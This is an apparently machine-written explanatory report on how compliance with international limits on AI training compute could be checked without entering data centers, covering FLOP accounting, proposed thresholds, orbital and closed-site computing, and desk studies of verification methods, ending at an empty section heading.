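# Verifying limits on AI training without physical access to the hardware

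## Limits on AI training and what checking them involves

A limit on AI training caps how much computation anyone may use to build an AI model. Researchers and campaign groups have proposed such limits as agreements between states, mostly because they fear that very capable models could escape human control or set off a conflict between major powers. Signatories would want evidence that the others were complying, and most proposals would at some point send inspectors into data centers (buildings that house large numbers of computers) to collect it. Verification without physical access concerns the evidence still available when inspectors cannot enter, for instance because the computers are on closed military sites, offshore, or on satellites, where several companies plan to put them.

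As of December 2026, no such limit between states is in force. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of the relevant technology, the international proposals were at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" in April, and all depended on technical mechanisms that did not yet exist in a form good enough for a treaty.

### Measuring a training run

Training builds a model by adjusting its internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until its output fits the data. Inference runs the finished model. Both consist of arithmetic, and AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built to do that arithmetic quickly. One operation on numbers such as 3.14 is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), define training compute as the total of all the operations that go into training a model. It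 is the product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in use × time

The share in use stays below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention both bottlenecks in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* as reasons why a cluster's theoretical speed is only a limited guide to what it can train.

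If a training run uses 10,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of an H100), and achieves 40% of that speed, it performs 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations per second. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With a tenth of the chips, it would take ten times as long. The total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, is therefore different from the speed of the hardware, which people write as FLOP/s or, confusingly, FLOPS.

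The formula is simple, but its inputs are open to dispute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, calculates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. That implies about 10^15 useful operations per second from each chip, two and a half times the rate in the example above. At the lower rate, the same run would take almost five years. Much of the gap comes from number format, since an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. MIRI concedes that the accounting rules need more work.

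Proposals also differ on which operations count. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pre-training, the large initial run, because that is where researchers have measured how capability grows with compute. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre also counts data preparation, fine-tuning (later training on a smaller set of examples) and any other computation that fed into the model. A developer close to a limit could exceed it under Aguirre's definition but not under Heim and Koessler's.

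### The proposed thresholds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from a team at MIRI, is the strictest of the recent proposals. It would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would need advance approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and would face no requirements for runs below 10^22. The agreement would also ban post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

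Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling, but it is less clear what happens at that ceiling. They attach "higher scrutiny" to it, whereas Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list it as a strict limit above which training is forbidden. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, and the earlier one describes a "pause button" that stops training above a threshold, so the group probably intends a prohibition.

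Two proposals set the ban at 10^27 FLOP. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) forbids training above that figure and requires a licence from 10^25 upward. A policy brief by the campaign group ControlAI also requires a training licence from 10^25 and asks applicants for a detailed plan for reducing risk. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023, revised 2025) proposes a hard cap of 10^27 on all the compute that goes into a model's output, mandatory reporting from 10^25, and tiered licences based on a model's capability. Aguirre's caps would start as national law in each country that hosts AI systems, followed by international agreements.

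| Proposal | Prohibits training above | Requires permission or a report above | Time for the 10,000 chips in the example to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring) | 2.9 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (cited as an example) | none given | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 7.9 years |
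| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (report) | 7.9 years |

The thresholds in older proposals vary even more. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and *Taking control* (2023) recommended a moratorium starting at 10^24 FLOP. Domestic rules also use compute thresholds, but they impose lighter duties. The European Union's AI Act treats models above 10^25 FLOP as posing "systemic risk", and a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but neither limits the size of a run.

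The proposals differ by a factor of a thousand because, as MIRI admits, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take. MIRI therefore sets its limit low, below the compute used to train models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The proposals limit compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while a model's capabilities show only afterwards, when it may be too late. But compute is a rough proxy for capability, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, about three times less each year by the estimate that MIRI uses. If that rate held for five years, a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^22, which the 10,000 chips in the example would complete in three hours.

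Lower thresholds are also harder to verify. MIRI points out that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000 chips, and it doubts that anyone could reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 chips, the size given in its own draft. The proposals with the widest safety margins are therefore the hardest to verify. Keeping a threshold fixed does not solve this problem, because the models that can be trained below it become more capable each year.

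### Verification, monitoring and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says its purposes are to detect violations, deter them, and let parties that comply show that they do. The board, a panel of independent scientists, considers compute one of the most promising things to verify because large-scale training needs a lot of it, it is physical and countable, and few companies make or own it. Algorithms and data, by contrast, are easy to copy and share.

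Monitoring gathers data, for example from a camera in a server hall or a meter on a power line, and somebody still has to decide whether the data fit the rule. Enforcement prevents or punishes breaches. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this division of labor to taxation: the tax code sets the rule, employers enforce it by withholding tax from wages, and auditors verify afterwards that people paid what they owed. A single chip can fill more than one of these roles. If it stops working once it has used up a licensed quota of FLOP, it enforces the limit, and if outsiders can read its counter, it also supplies evidence. But a state can have excellent evidence and no means of acting on it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response to a violation out of their analysis.

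Judging a declaration involves checking what nuclear inspectors call correctness and completeness. A declaration is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Suppose a state declares that a data center has 10,000 chips and that they ran only inference all year. The declaration is incorrect if the data center has 12,000 chips, or if the chips spent March training a model. If a state accurately describes four data centers but omits a fifth, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Better cameras in the four declared data centers would not reveal the fifth, so evidence of it has to come from somewhere else.

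### Three tasks for any regime

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, follow the MIRI draft in dividing the verification of a compute limit into three tasks. The first is to check that known chips obey the limit. The second is to account for new chips as they leave the factory. The third is to find hidden chips, meaning existing chips that nobody has declared. The first task is about correctness, and the other two are about completeness.

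For known chips, Koopmanschap and Barten describe many checks: chips gathered into monitored facilities, inspectors with continuing access, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, functions on the chips themselves, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. They expect this to be enough, mainly because if doubts remain, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can keep checking that the chips stay off. That reasoning is sound when inspectors can enter the building. Their confidence does not carry over to sites that inspectors cannot enter, because the fallback is also weaker there, since someone outside has to establish that a machine is off.

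New chips are the easiest of the three to check because their supply chain is unusually narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking every chip from the factory through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. If tracking failed, states could halt production at the few plants involved. Most of this tracking happens well before a chip reaches a data center, so lack of access to the site affects only the final step. At that step, whoever is tracking the chips learns that they went in, but very little about what happens to them next.

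Koopmanschap and Barten are most pessimistic about finding hidden chips. Of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest secret cluster. A million chips as fast as those in the example would take 29 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit under the most permissive ban being considered. Nothing suggests that anyone has gathered so many in one place, and they think even a cluster a tenth of that size would be difficult to hide. But the smaller a facility is, the more it looks like an ordinary building, so they expect finding hidden chips to become unworkable before the other verification tasks as thresholds fall.

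The analysis covers only technical feasibility, leaving out legal objections and questions of sovereignty. It also does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, where a refusal to admit inspectors would be most likely.

### What entry gives an inspector, and three ways of lacking it

An inspector inside a data center can count the chips and compare the number with the declaration. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its research on verification adds that inspectors could examine chips for tampering, audit the site's security and leave cameras behind. Seals on racks and cabinets would show at the next visit whether anyone had opened them. Instruments on power and network cables would record how heavily the chips are used and how much they communicate, which is a lot in large-scale training. Inspectors can also interview staff about what the machines have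 been doing, and take samples of computation, such as a portion of the logged work, to rerun on hardware that both sides trust. MIRI notes that even temporary access to sample workloads would let inspectors learn which patterns of power use and network traffic belong to harmless work, making later monitoring from outside much more effective.

Inspections are attractive in practice because they could start almost immediately with existing technology. The alternative is to build the checks into the chips, so that they report their location or activity without a visit, but experts disagree widely about how feasible this is. The estimates the UN board heard for hardware that rival states could rely on ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first, with mechanisms on the chips taking over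 some of the work later. They regard remote methods as immature and doubt that such methods would work if nobody knew where the chips were. Several desk studies have since sorted the checks by the access they require.

"No access" can mean rather different things, however, and the difference lies in what the inspector already knows.

An inspector who has never had access to a site, such as a closed military facility, must start with outside evidence. This may include satellite images, purchase records, figures for electricity use, and accounts from people who once worked there. Such evidence may allow an estimate of how many chips a building could hold, but the owner's claims about what is inside remain unverified. Inspectors looking for hidden chips normally work under these conditions, because an owner who denies that a site exists will not invite them in. Entry helps in these cases only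 at the end, when a visit at short notice can confirm or dispel a suspicion.

Inspectors know much more if they had access to the hardware before it went into service than if they had never had access. For example, before the launch of a satellite carrying AI chips, they could count and examine the chips, apply seals and attach instruments. After launch, they could not inspect a seal in person or replace a faulty sensor. They would depend on the signals the satellite sent down and on their confidence that nobody had interfered with the source. They would have good evidence of which chips were launched, but only indirect evidence of what the chips were computing.

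If a state expels inspectors or leaves the agreement, the inspectors keep their old chip counts and records of power use but lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record of where each controlled item has been and what was done with it. The last inventory remains accurate for the day of the last visit, but chips may have left or arrived since. A camera still running in the hall helps only as long as its pictures reach the inspectors and they have reason to believe them. If the state later lets the team back in, a new count will show which chips are there but not what they computed in the meantime.

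## Evidence that training could move to orbit or other closed sites

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips and run computations for users on Earth. The United States has licensed one very large fleet, and a few small satellites have already run AI models. The only evidence for anything larger is cost estimates and company plans. Closed sites on the ground are a more immediate problem, because at least one already has enough chips to exceed the lowest proposed training limit within two weeks.

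### The cost of computing in orbit

The main attraction of orbit is energy. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the boundary between day and night, is in sunlight almost all the time. Its solar panels produce three to five times as much energy as they would at a good site on the ground, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a study by Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI.

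Forethought estimates what 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing would cost over five years in six scenarios, each with the same $25.6 billion of computing hardware. The scenarios on Earth also include power, cooling, buildings, land, staff and taxes, with construction costs spread over 20 years. Those in orbit instead include solar panels, radiators, satellite bodies and launches, all written off after five years, about the working life of a Starlink communications satellite. Subtracting the hardware cost from each total gives the cost of housing and running the hardware.

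| Scenario | Total for 1 GW over five years | Total without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Earth, off the grid with full battery backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Earth, off the grid with solar and gas | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit, launch at $100 per kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
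| Orbit, launch at $50 per kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

Training in orbit becomes competitive at a launch price of about $100 per kg, compared with roughly $1,500 today. Cheaper launches alone might not be enough, since the $100 scenario also assumes lighter servers and warmer, more efficient radiators.

Only Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX is developing, seems likely to bring the price down that far in the near term. Forethought estimates that building one costs $90 million, with $60 million for the booster and $30 million for the upper stage. If each part flew ten times, a flight would cost $9 million in hardware and $5 million in operations, or $93 per kg for a 150-tonne load. If SpaceX could reuse only the booster, the price would be about $228 per kg. As of early 2026, SpaceX had reflown a booster but had never recovered an upper stage for reuse.

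Another difficulty is that technicians can't replace failed chips in orbit as they do on Earth, so the panels and radiators that served those chips go to waste. Forethought assumes that a satellite loses 9% of its computing power each year. After five years 0.91^5, or 62%, would remain, so the model adds 38% to the cost of everything except the chips. The 9% is based on a cluster of 16,384 H100s at Meta, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. That would be about 17% a year if every failure had killed a chip, so the 9% presumably leaves out the less serious failures. Nobody knows the rate for a large fleet in orbit, and the model does not include chips lost to radiation.

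Cooling looks like a less serious obstacle than many critics suppose. In a vacuum, a satellite can shed heat only as infrared radiation, which requires a large surface. SpaceX's first planned design, the AI1, would run at about 120 kilowatts (kW). Forethought calculates that a square meter of panel at 20°C radiates 633 watts, so an AI1 would need about 190 square meters. That is plausible for a satellite of 70 to 75 meters, the size given by Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. It is less certain that the radiators can be light enough. Forethought assumes they shed 175 watts per kilogram, against 13 for those on the International Space Station, and nobody has flown such light radiators at the necessary scale. With radiators like the station's, an AI1 would need nine tonnes of them instead of about 700 kilograms.

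Forethought concludes that orbit will probably not hold a meaningful share of the world's computing power before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first, though it could take much of the new capacity in the 2030s. Its scenarios vary widely. In the slow one, rockets carry about 4 GW into orbit during 2031. In the fast one, up to 100 GW is running in orbit by the end of 2030, after a year with more than 10,000 launches. US approvals currently allow about 145 Starship launches a year, enough for roughly 0.5 GW.

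Canales (2026) is much more skeptical in *Starmind*, a briefing for the satellite industry that reviews four independent cost models. Those models put computing in orbit at about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost on the ground, whereas Forethought's least favorable orbital scenario puts it at 1.3 times the cost of a data center on the grid. Canales expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, citing SpaceX's statement that its goal of 100 GW a year would take thousands of launches annually. Canales once worked at Viasat, a satellite operator that opposed SpaceX's application, but the launch figures do not depend on that connection, because Forethought uses the same ceiling of 145 launches.

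### From satellites to training runs

A small share of the world's computing power could still be large relative to a training limit. At 120 kilowatts each, about 83 satellites would make a 10-megawatt cluster, and about 8,300 would make a 1-gigawatt cluster.

An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kW, so one satellite could run about 94 H100s if all its power went to servers. The 10,000-chip cluster that reaches 10^25 FLOP in 29 days would then need about 106 satellites. In Forethought's slow scenario, each launch carries about 3.7 MW of computing, so four launches would be enough for the cluster. Even a pilot fleet of the kind Canales expects might be large enough to run it.

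A single satellite would need about ten months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose, and it would have nearly six times as many chips as they would allow outside a monitored facility. It would need more than eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, which is longer than it is likely to last. Larger runs would therefore depend on the links between many satellites training one model together.

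In the usual method of training on many chips, the work proceeds in steps:

1. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes a different portion of the data.
2. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of the adjustments that its data suggest for every number in the model.
3. The groups exchange their gradients and average them.
4. Every group makes the same adjustments, and the next step begins.

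All the groups must wait for the slowest exchange, and a large run repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Suppose a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and the gradient uses two bytes for each. One copy of the gradient is 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 trillion bits. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per adjustable number for each word fragment in the data. A step on four million fragments therefore takes 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, which the 10,000 chips in the example finish in 0.6 seconds.

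The exchange takes much longer over the laser links now on sale. Starcloud, a startup that wants to build data centers in orbit, plans a 200-kW satellite called Starcloud-3 with two laser terminals. Each would carry up to 25 gigabits per second over distances of up to 4,000 kilometers, according to isstracker.pl's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*. Sending one copy of the gradient through such a terminal would take 64 seconds, so the chips would spend about 99% of their time waiting. At 100 gigabits per second, the top of the range Forethought gives for commercial links, it would still take 16 seconds.

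Inference needs far less bandwidth than training. A model of that size fits in the memory of a few H100s, so one satellite can hold all of it and answer each request without communicating with the others. Only requests and replies have to travel between the satellite and the ground. A thousand-word reply is about six kilobytes, so a link of 25 gigabits per second could carry some 500,000 of them every second. The trip to the ground adds a few milliseconds. Radiation sometimes flips a bit in memory, but this does less harm in inference because the operator can reload a clean copy of the model, whereas an error during training might spread into later steps. Forethought expects error-correcting codes to deal with most of these errors and regards bandwidth as the main obstacle, so it expects inference to move to orbit before training does.

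Engineers are trying to increase the bandwidth between satellites. In Project Suncatcher, which Google announced in November 2025, satellites would fly in tight formation, a kilometer or less apart, because laser links can carry more data over short distances. Google suggests that 1 to 2 terabits per second may be possible between a pair of transceivers. Sending the gradient in the example would then take about one second, close to the time the calculation takes, but the satellites would have to hold formation and keep their lasers aimed precisely. Starcloud's longer-term design would avoid laser links within a cluster by docking modules of about 40 MW to a central structure, but nobody has attempted this kind of assembly in space.

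Researchers have also developed training methods in which groups of chips exchange updates much less often, usually with some loss of efficiency. The bandwidth argument is therefore a good reason to expect inference in orbit before training, but it does not rule out training there.

### SpaceX's license and what it permits

SpaceX applied on January 30, 2026 to launch up to one million data center satellites, a system it now calls Starmind. The US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), then invited public comment. In March, SpaceX answered the objectors in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), promising "unprecedented computing power in orbit". The FCC approved the plan on November 25 in order DA 26-1273, rejecting objections from Amazon's satellite business, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society. This was the first US authorization for a constellation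 of data centers in space.

The FCC's order grants only part of SpaceX's application and defers the rest, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the conditions. SpaceX proposed six altitude bands between 500 and 1,002 kilometers, and the FCC accepted its plan for avoiding debris in only the two below 600 kilometers. Before using the other four, SpaceX must file a final debris plan and have its license modified. This restriction is considerable because, as Canales reads the company's own layout, nearly all of the satellites would be above 600 kilometers.

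To keep the license, SpaceX must have one satellite working in its assigned orbit by November 25, 2033. It must have 100,000 by the same date in 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If 145 launches a year carry satellites with a total power of 0.5 GW, that is about 4,200 satellites as powerful as the AI1. At that rate, launching the 100,000 due by 2035 would take 24 years. To meet its deadlines, SpaceX will need far more launches than regulators now allow, or much lighter satellites.

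The license is good evidence that the US government will let SpaceX build the system, but not that SpaceX can or will build it. The FCC did not require a bond, which a company forfeits if it fails to build, and declined to judge whether orbital data centers make commercial sense. SpaceX is more cautious with investors than in public. It warned them that its plans for AI in orbit are unproven and may never become commercially viable, according to Satellite Today (2026), citing Reuters.

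The license will also give outsiders a little information they could use. SpaceX must report twice a year how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from operation, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). GeekRadar adds that the satellites will normally communicate by laser through the Starlink network, with direct radio links to the ground as a backup for control. The published conditions cover radio frequencies, debris and the number of satellites, but not the computing on board, which the FCC does not regulate.

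SpaceX has competitors. Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, counts nine companies on a list kept by the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with the use of space. Five are American and will need the FCC's approval for their radio links, but so far only SpaceX has it. In March 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced a module designed for use in space.

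### What has run in orbit so far

The hardware already in orbit is tiny by comparison. Starcloud-1, a 60-kilogram test satellite launched in 2025, carries one H100. CNBC reported in December 2025 that Starcloud had used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare and to run Gemma, an open model from Google. At the rate in the earlier examples, one H100 running continuously for a year would perform about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. A training run on Shakespeare uses a minute fraction of that. The yearly total is just above the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval for training, and about an eightieth of the level at which they would ban it.

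China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Qwen3, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Google's evidence for Suncatcher comes from tests on the ground, where its engineers exposed one of the company's AI chips, a Trillium TPU, to a proton beam. The chip's memory first showed irregularities at nearly three times the radiation dose that a shielded chip would receive in five years at an altitude of 550 kilometers. The chip had not failed permanently even at 20 times the five-year dose.

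These results show that ordinary AI chips can work in orbit, at least for a while, and that a single chip can complete a small training run there. They provide little evidence about failure rates in a large fleet, and none of the reports describes several satellites training one model together. That demonstration would matter most for a treaty, because any run much above 10^24 FLOP would require satellites to train together.

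### Who can reach a satellite

Once a satellite is in orbit, neither inspectors nor its owner can physically reach it. Forethought notes that an orbital data center has no staff or maintenance visits, and that its builder can leave out docking ports, data sockets and removable storage. Forethought counts this as a security advantage, since thieves and disloyal employees could not reach the hardware either. The number of working chips is also unusually stable, because it can only fall unless somebody sends up a servicing craft or adds a module to a station.

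Inspectors can check the satellites by hand only before launch, and the operator can still send new programs and models from the ground afterward. In SpaceX's case, one company would build the satellites, launch them and carry their data over its own network. Since acquiring xAI, it also trains some of the most advanced models. Inspectors would depend on SpaceX's cooperation, or on pressure from the US government, at every stage.

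### Closed sites on Earth

Training in a fenced compound on land avoids these engineering problems, because staff can replace dead chips and connect the rest with short cables. The only barrier for inspectors is that they don't have permission to enter.

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs US nuclear weapons, is a clear example of a closed site with enough computing power for large training runs. Its supercomputer Venado has 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper units, each of which includes an AI chip of the same generation as the H100. In 2025 the laboratory moved Venado to a classified network, where its scientists use models from OpenAI. At the rate in the earlier examples, Venado could perform 10^24 FLOP in about 11 days and 10^25 in less than four months. Nothing public suggests that anyone has used it for a run of that size. Cleared staff can reach the machine, but a foreign inspector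 would need permission to enter a nuclear weapons laboratory. Outsiders know about Venado because Los Alamos chose to publicize it, which a state trying to hide such a machine would not do.

Commercial data centers may also move onto military land. In October 2025 the US Air Force invited companies to bid for leases to build AI data centers on about 3,100 acres at five of its bases. The companies would own the chips and employ the technicians, while the Air Force would control the surrounding base. An inspector could need permission from both the company and the Air Force.

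Undersea examples are fewer and smaller. In 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick sank a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Nobody could repair the servers until Microsoft raised the cylinder two years later, yet they failed at only an eighth of the rate of a comparable group on land. Microsoft credited the dry nitrogen inside and the absence of people bumping into things. The result gives some support to the idea that computers could run for years without maintenance, but the experiment did not test the effects of radiation or the reliability of AI chips under heavy load. Microsoft has since ended the project.

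Chinese companies have put commercial data centers underwater off Hainan and Shanghai. The Shanghai project has a planned capacity of 24 MW, which could power nearly 19,000 H100s. Nautilus Data Technologies built a floating data center of about 7 MW on a barge in the port of Stockton, California, where staff could walk aboard. These sites are all in ports or coastal waters, so the coastal state can decide who goes there. Reaching hardware on the seabed also requires a ship and the owner's help. A vessel on the high seas would be mainly under the jurisdiction of the state whose flag it flies.

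Control can also be divided when a data center is in a third country. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would take part in Stargate UAE, a 1-GW data center in Abu Dhabi. G42, an Emirati company, is to build it, and OpenAI and the American company Oracle are to operate it. The operators' staff can reach the chips, the Emirati government controls entry to the country, and the United States can attach conditions to the export of the chips. If the United States signed a training limit and the Emirates did not, American consent alone would not give inspectors access to the site.

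A host country can even give up its own right to enter a data center. Since 2017, Estonia has had an agreement with Luxembourg to keep copies of important government databases in a data center there. Luxembourg treats the rooms much like an embassy, and its officials may not enter without Estonia's consent. The agreement covers public records rather than AI training, but it shows that two friendly states can legally close a computer room to everyone else, including the host country's police.

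## Desk studies of which checks need entry to the site

Since 2024, five desk studies have examined the ways of checking an AI agreement and the access each one requires. They drew on published research, older treaties and conversations with experts, and none of them tried a check on a working data center. Their conclusions are more alike than they sound, because in all five, finding out what a chip is computing requires either physical access to the hardware, in the factory or the data center, or someone with inside knowledge. Outsiders with neither can still learn a good deal about how many chips exist and who bought them.

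### How the studies treat access

Wasil, Reed and colleagues give the simplest account in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). They reviewed research on AI verification and on agreements in other fields, spoke informally with experts, and identified ten methods for detecting unauthorized training runs and data centers. For each method, they give a precedent and an example of how a state might evade it. They do not claim to have searched systematically.

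Wasil and colleagues sort the methods by whose consent is necessary. Five need none from the state under suspicion: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, and records of energy use, customs and finance. Three need that state to admit inspectors to its data centers, chip factories or AI developers. The other two need chip makers to build in functions that report where a chip is or how it is used. Wasil and colleagues call the first five "national technical means", a term that in arms control covers only a state's own instruments for watching others from outside their territory, such as satellites and seismometers. They consider these five a useful start, able to reveal large facilities and odd patterns in imports or power use, but poor at showing what software is running. Inspections are more reliable but need the suspected state's permission.

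Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, ask how the United States and China could check on each other. Working at MIRI, they reviewed the literature, consulted experts and gave each mechanism a rough rating for feasibility. They assume that the violator is one of the world's most capable states, with billions of dollars to spend on avoiding detection. But they also assume that governments are as committed to cooperation as the United States was to its response to the September 11 attacks. Under these assumptions, they think states could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. If inspectors can't enter a site, the technology has to be ready, and in November 2024 they thought that chips able to report their location securely were at least two years away.

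The most technical of the five studies is *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND. They adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, and looked on paper for ways around each check. They also interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They used the interviews to catch errors and settle technical points, not to poll the specialists on whether verification would work.

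In this framework, a verifier has to establish four things:

1. The declared work took place as declared.
2. That work obeyed the rules.
3. The known data centers did no other large-scale work.
4. Nobody has a large collection of chips hidden elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four. One uses security functions inside the chips, one uses devices that record the data passing between chips, and one uses sensors that measure things like power. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until much more research is done. They treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements.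 They consider only large-scale work, meaning thousands of advanced chips running for several months.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and 25 others from the University of Oxford and elsewhere, assesses whether states could verify the kinds of agreement they might want, both today and after five years of serious effort. They judge that states could not verify rules on what data centers compute, which would include a training limit, today but could after five years, though elsewhere they say "within a few years". Their scheme requires a great deal of access, however. Both sides would inspect all the relevant hardware and then monitor it continuously. They would also build a neutral data center together, where software could examine each side's secret data and report only whether that side had complied.

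Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the other four studies, and sorted the proposed policies by task. They found 15 kinds of policy for checking known chips, 11 for tracking new ones and only 8 for finding hidden ones. All eight proposals except Aguirre's include on-site inspections.

The five studies are not independent, so their agreement on a point supports it less than agreement among five separate inquiries would. Scher also contributed to the Oxford report, as did Miles Brundage, one of Baker's co-authors. Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with several suggestions, and Koopmanschap and Barten take their system of monitored facilities from the draft treaty that Scher led.

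### What each check requires

The table sorts the main checks by what access to the data center they need. Some checks that need no entry still depend on the state's cooperation in other ways.

| Access to the data center | Check | What it depends on | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry, usually repeated | Counting chips and matching their identifiers | The state admits inspectors | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
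| Entry, usually repeated | Cameras and monitored gates that show chips arriving or leaving | Inspectors can install the cameras and examine them later | Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues |
| Entry, usually repeated | Limits on how fast groups of chips exchange data | Visits and cameras confirm that nobody has changed the cabling | Scher and Thiergart |
| Entry, usually repeated | Network recorders and power sensors in tamper-evident cases | Inspectors return to examine a sample of the cases | Baker and colleagues |
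| One visit or installation | A monitoring processor sealed in with the AI chip | The case withstands the chip's owner | Scher and Thiergart |
| One visit or installation | Comparing power use with a reading from an earlier inspection | Inspectors once saw the code, and the meter remains trustworthy | Scher and Thiergart |
| Installation at the factory | Chips that report their location or need a license to run | Chip makers cooperate, and the chip's security holds | Wasil and colleagues; Baker and colleagues |
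| None | Inspections of chip factories | Entry to the factory instead | Wasil and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| None | Satellite images | The site has features that show from above | Wasil and colleagues; Koopmanschap and Barten |
| None | Electricity records | The power company cooperates, or spies obtain the data | Koopmanschap and Barten; Wasil and colleagues |
| None | Customs and financial records | The chips or payments pass through the records | Wasil and colleagues |
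| None | Whistleblowers | Somebody knows and can speak safely | All five |
| None | Interviews with staff | The state lets its people talk | Baker and colleagues; Scher and Thiergart |
| None | Intelligence work | A capable agency, whose evidence others believe | Baker and colleagues |

The checks that need only one visit matter most for satellites, which inspectors could examine before launch but not afterward. Most of these few checks depend on tamper-proofing. A tamper-evident case shows interference only to someone who inspects it, so Baker and colleagues would have inspectors return to examine random samples. A tamper-proof case would make those visits unnecessary by preventing interference or, in some designs, destroying the chip in response. Baker and colleagues regard tamper-proofing as a major unsolved problem. Unless engineers solve it, several checks that seem to need only one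 installation visit will need regular access.

The studies also disagree about how much an outsider can do alone. Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring among the methods that need no consent, since a state might obtain grid data by espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as needing the power company's cooperation, which a rival government could easily refuse. They also note that aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over. The state that wants to keep inspectors out of a closed military site is likely to control both the site's airspace and its electricity supply.

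Most checks that need no entry concern the number and location of chips. Outsiders can get evidence of what the chips in a known building are computing only from people and, much less certainly, from electricity records. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a data center using more power than its declared work requires might be running an unauthorized job. They add that power measurements may be too coarse to catch anything but large violations, and that nobody has shown the method works in practice.

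### Accounting for chips before they arrive

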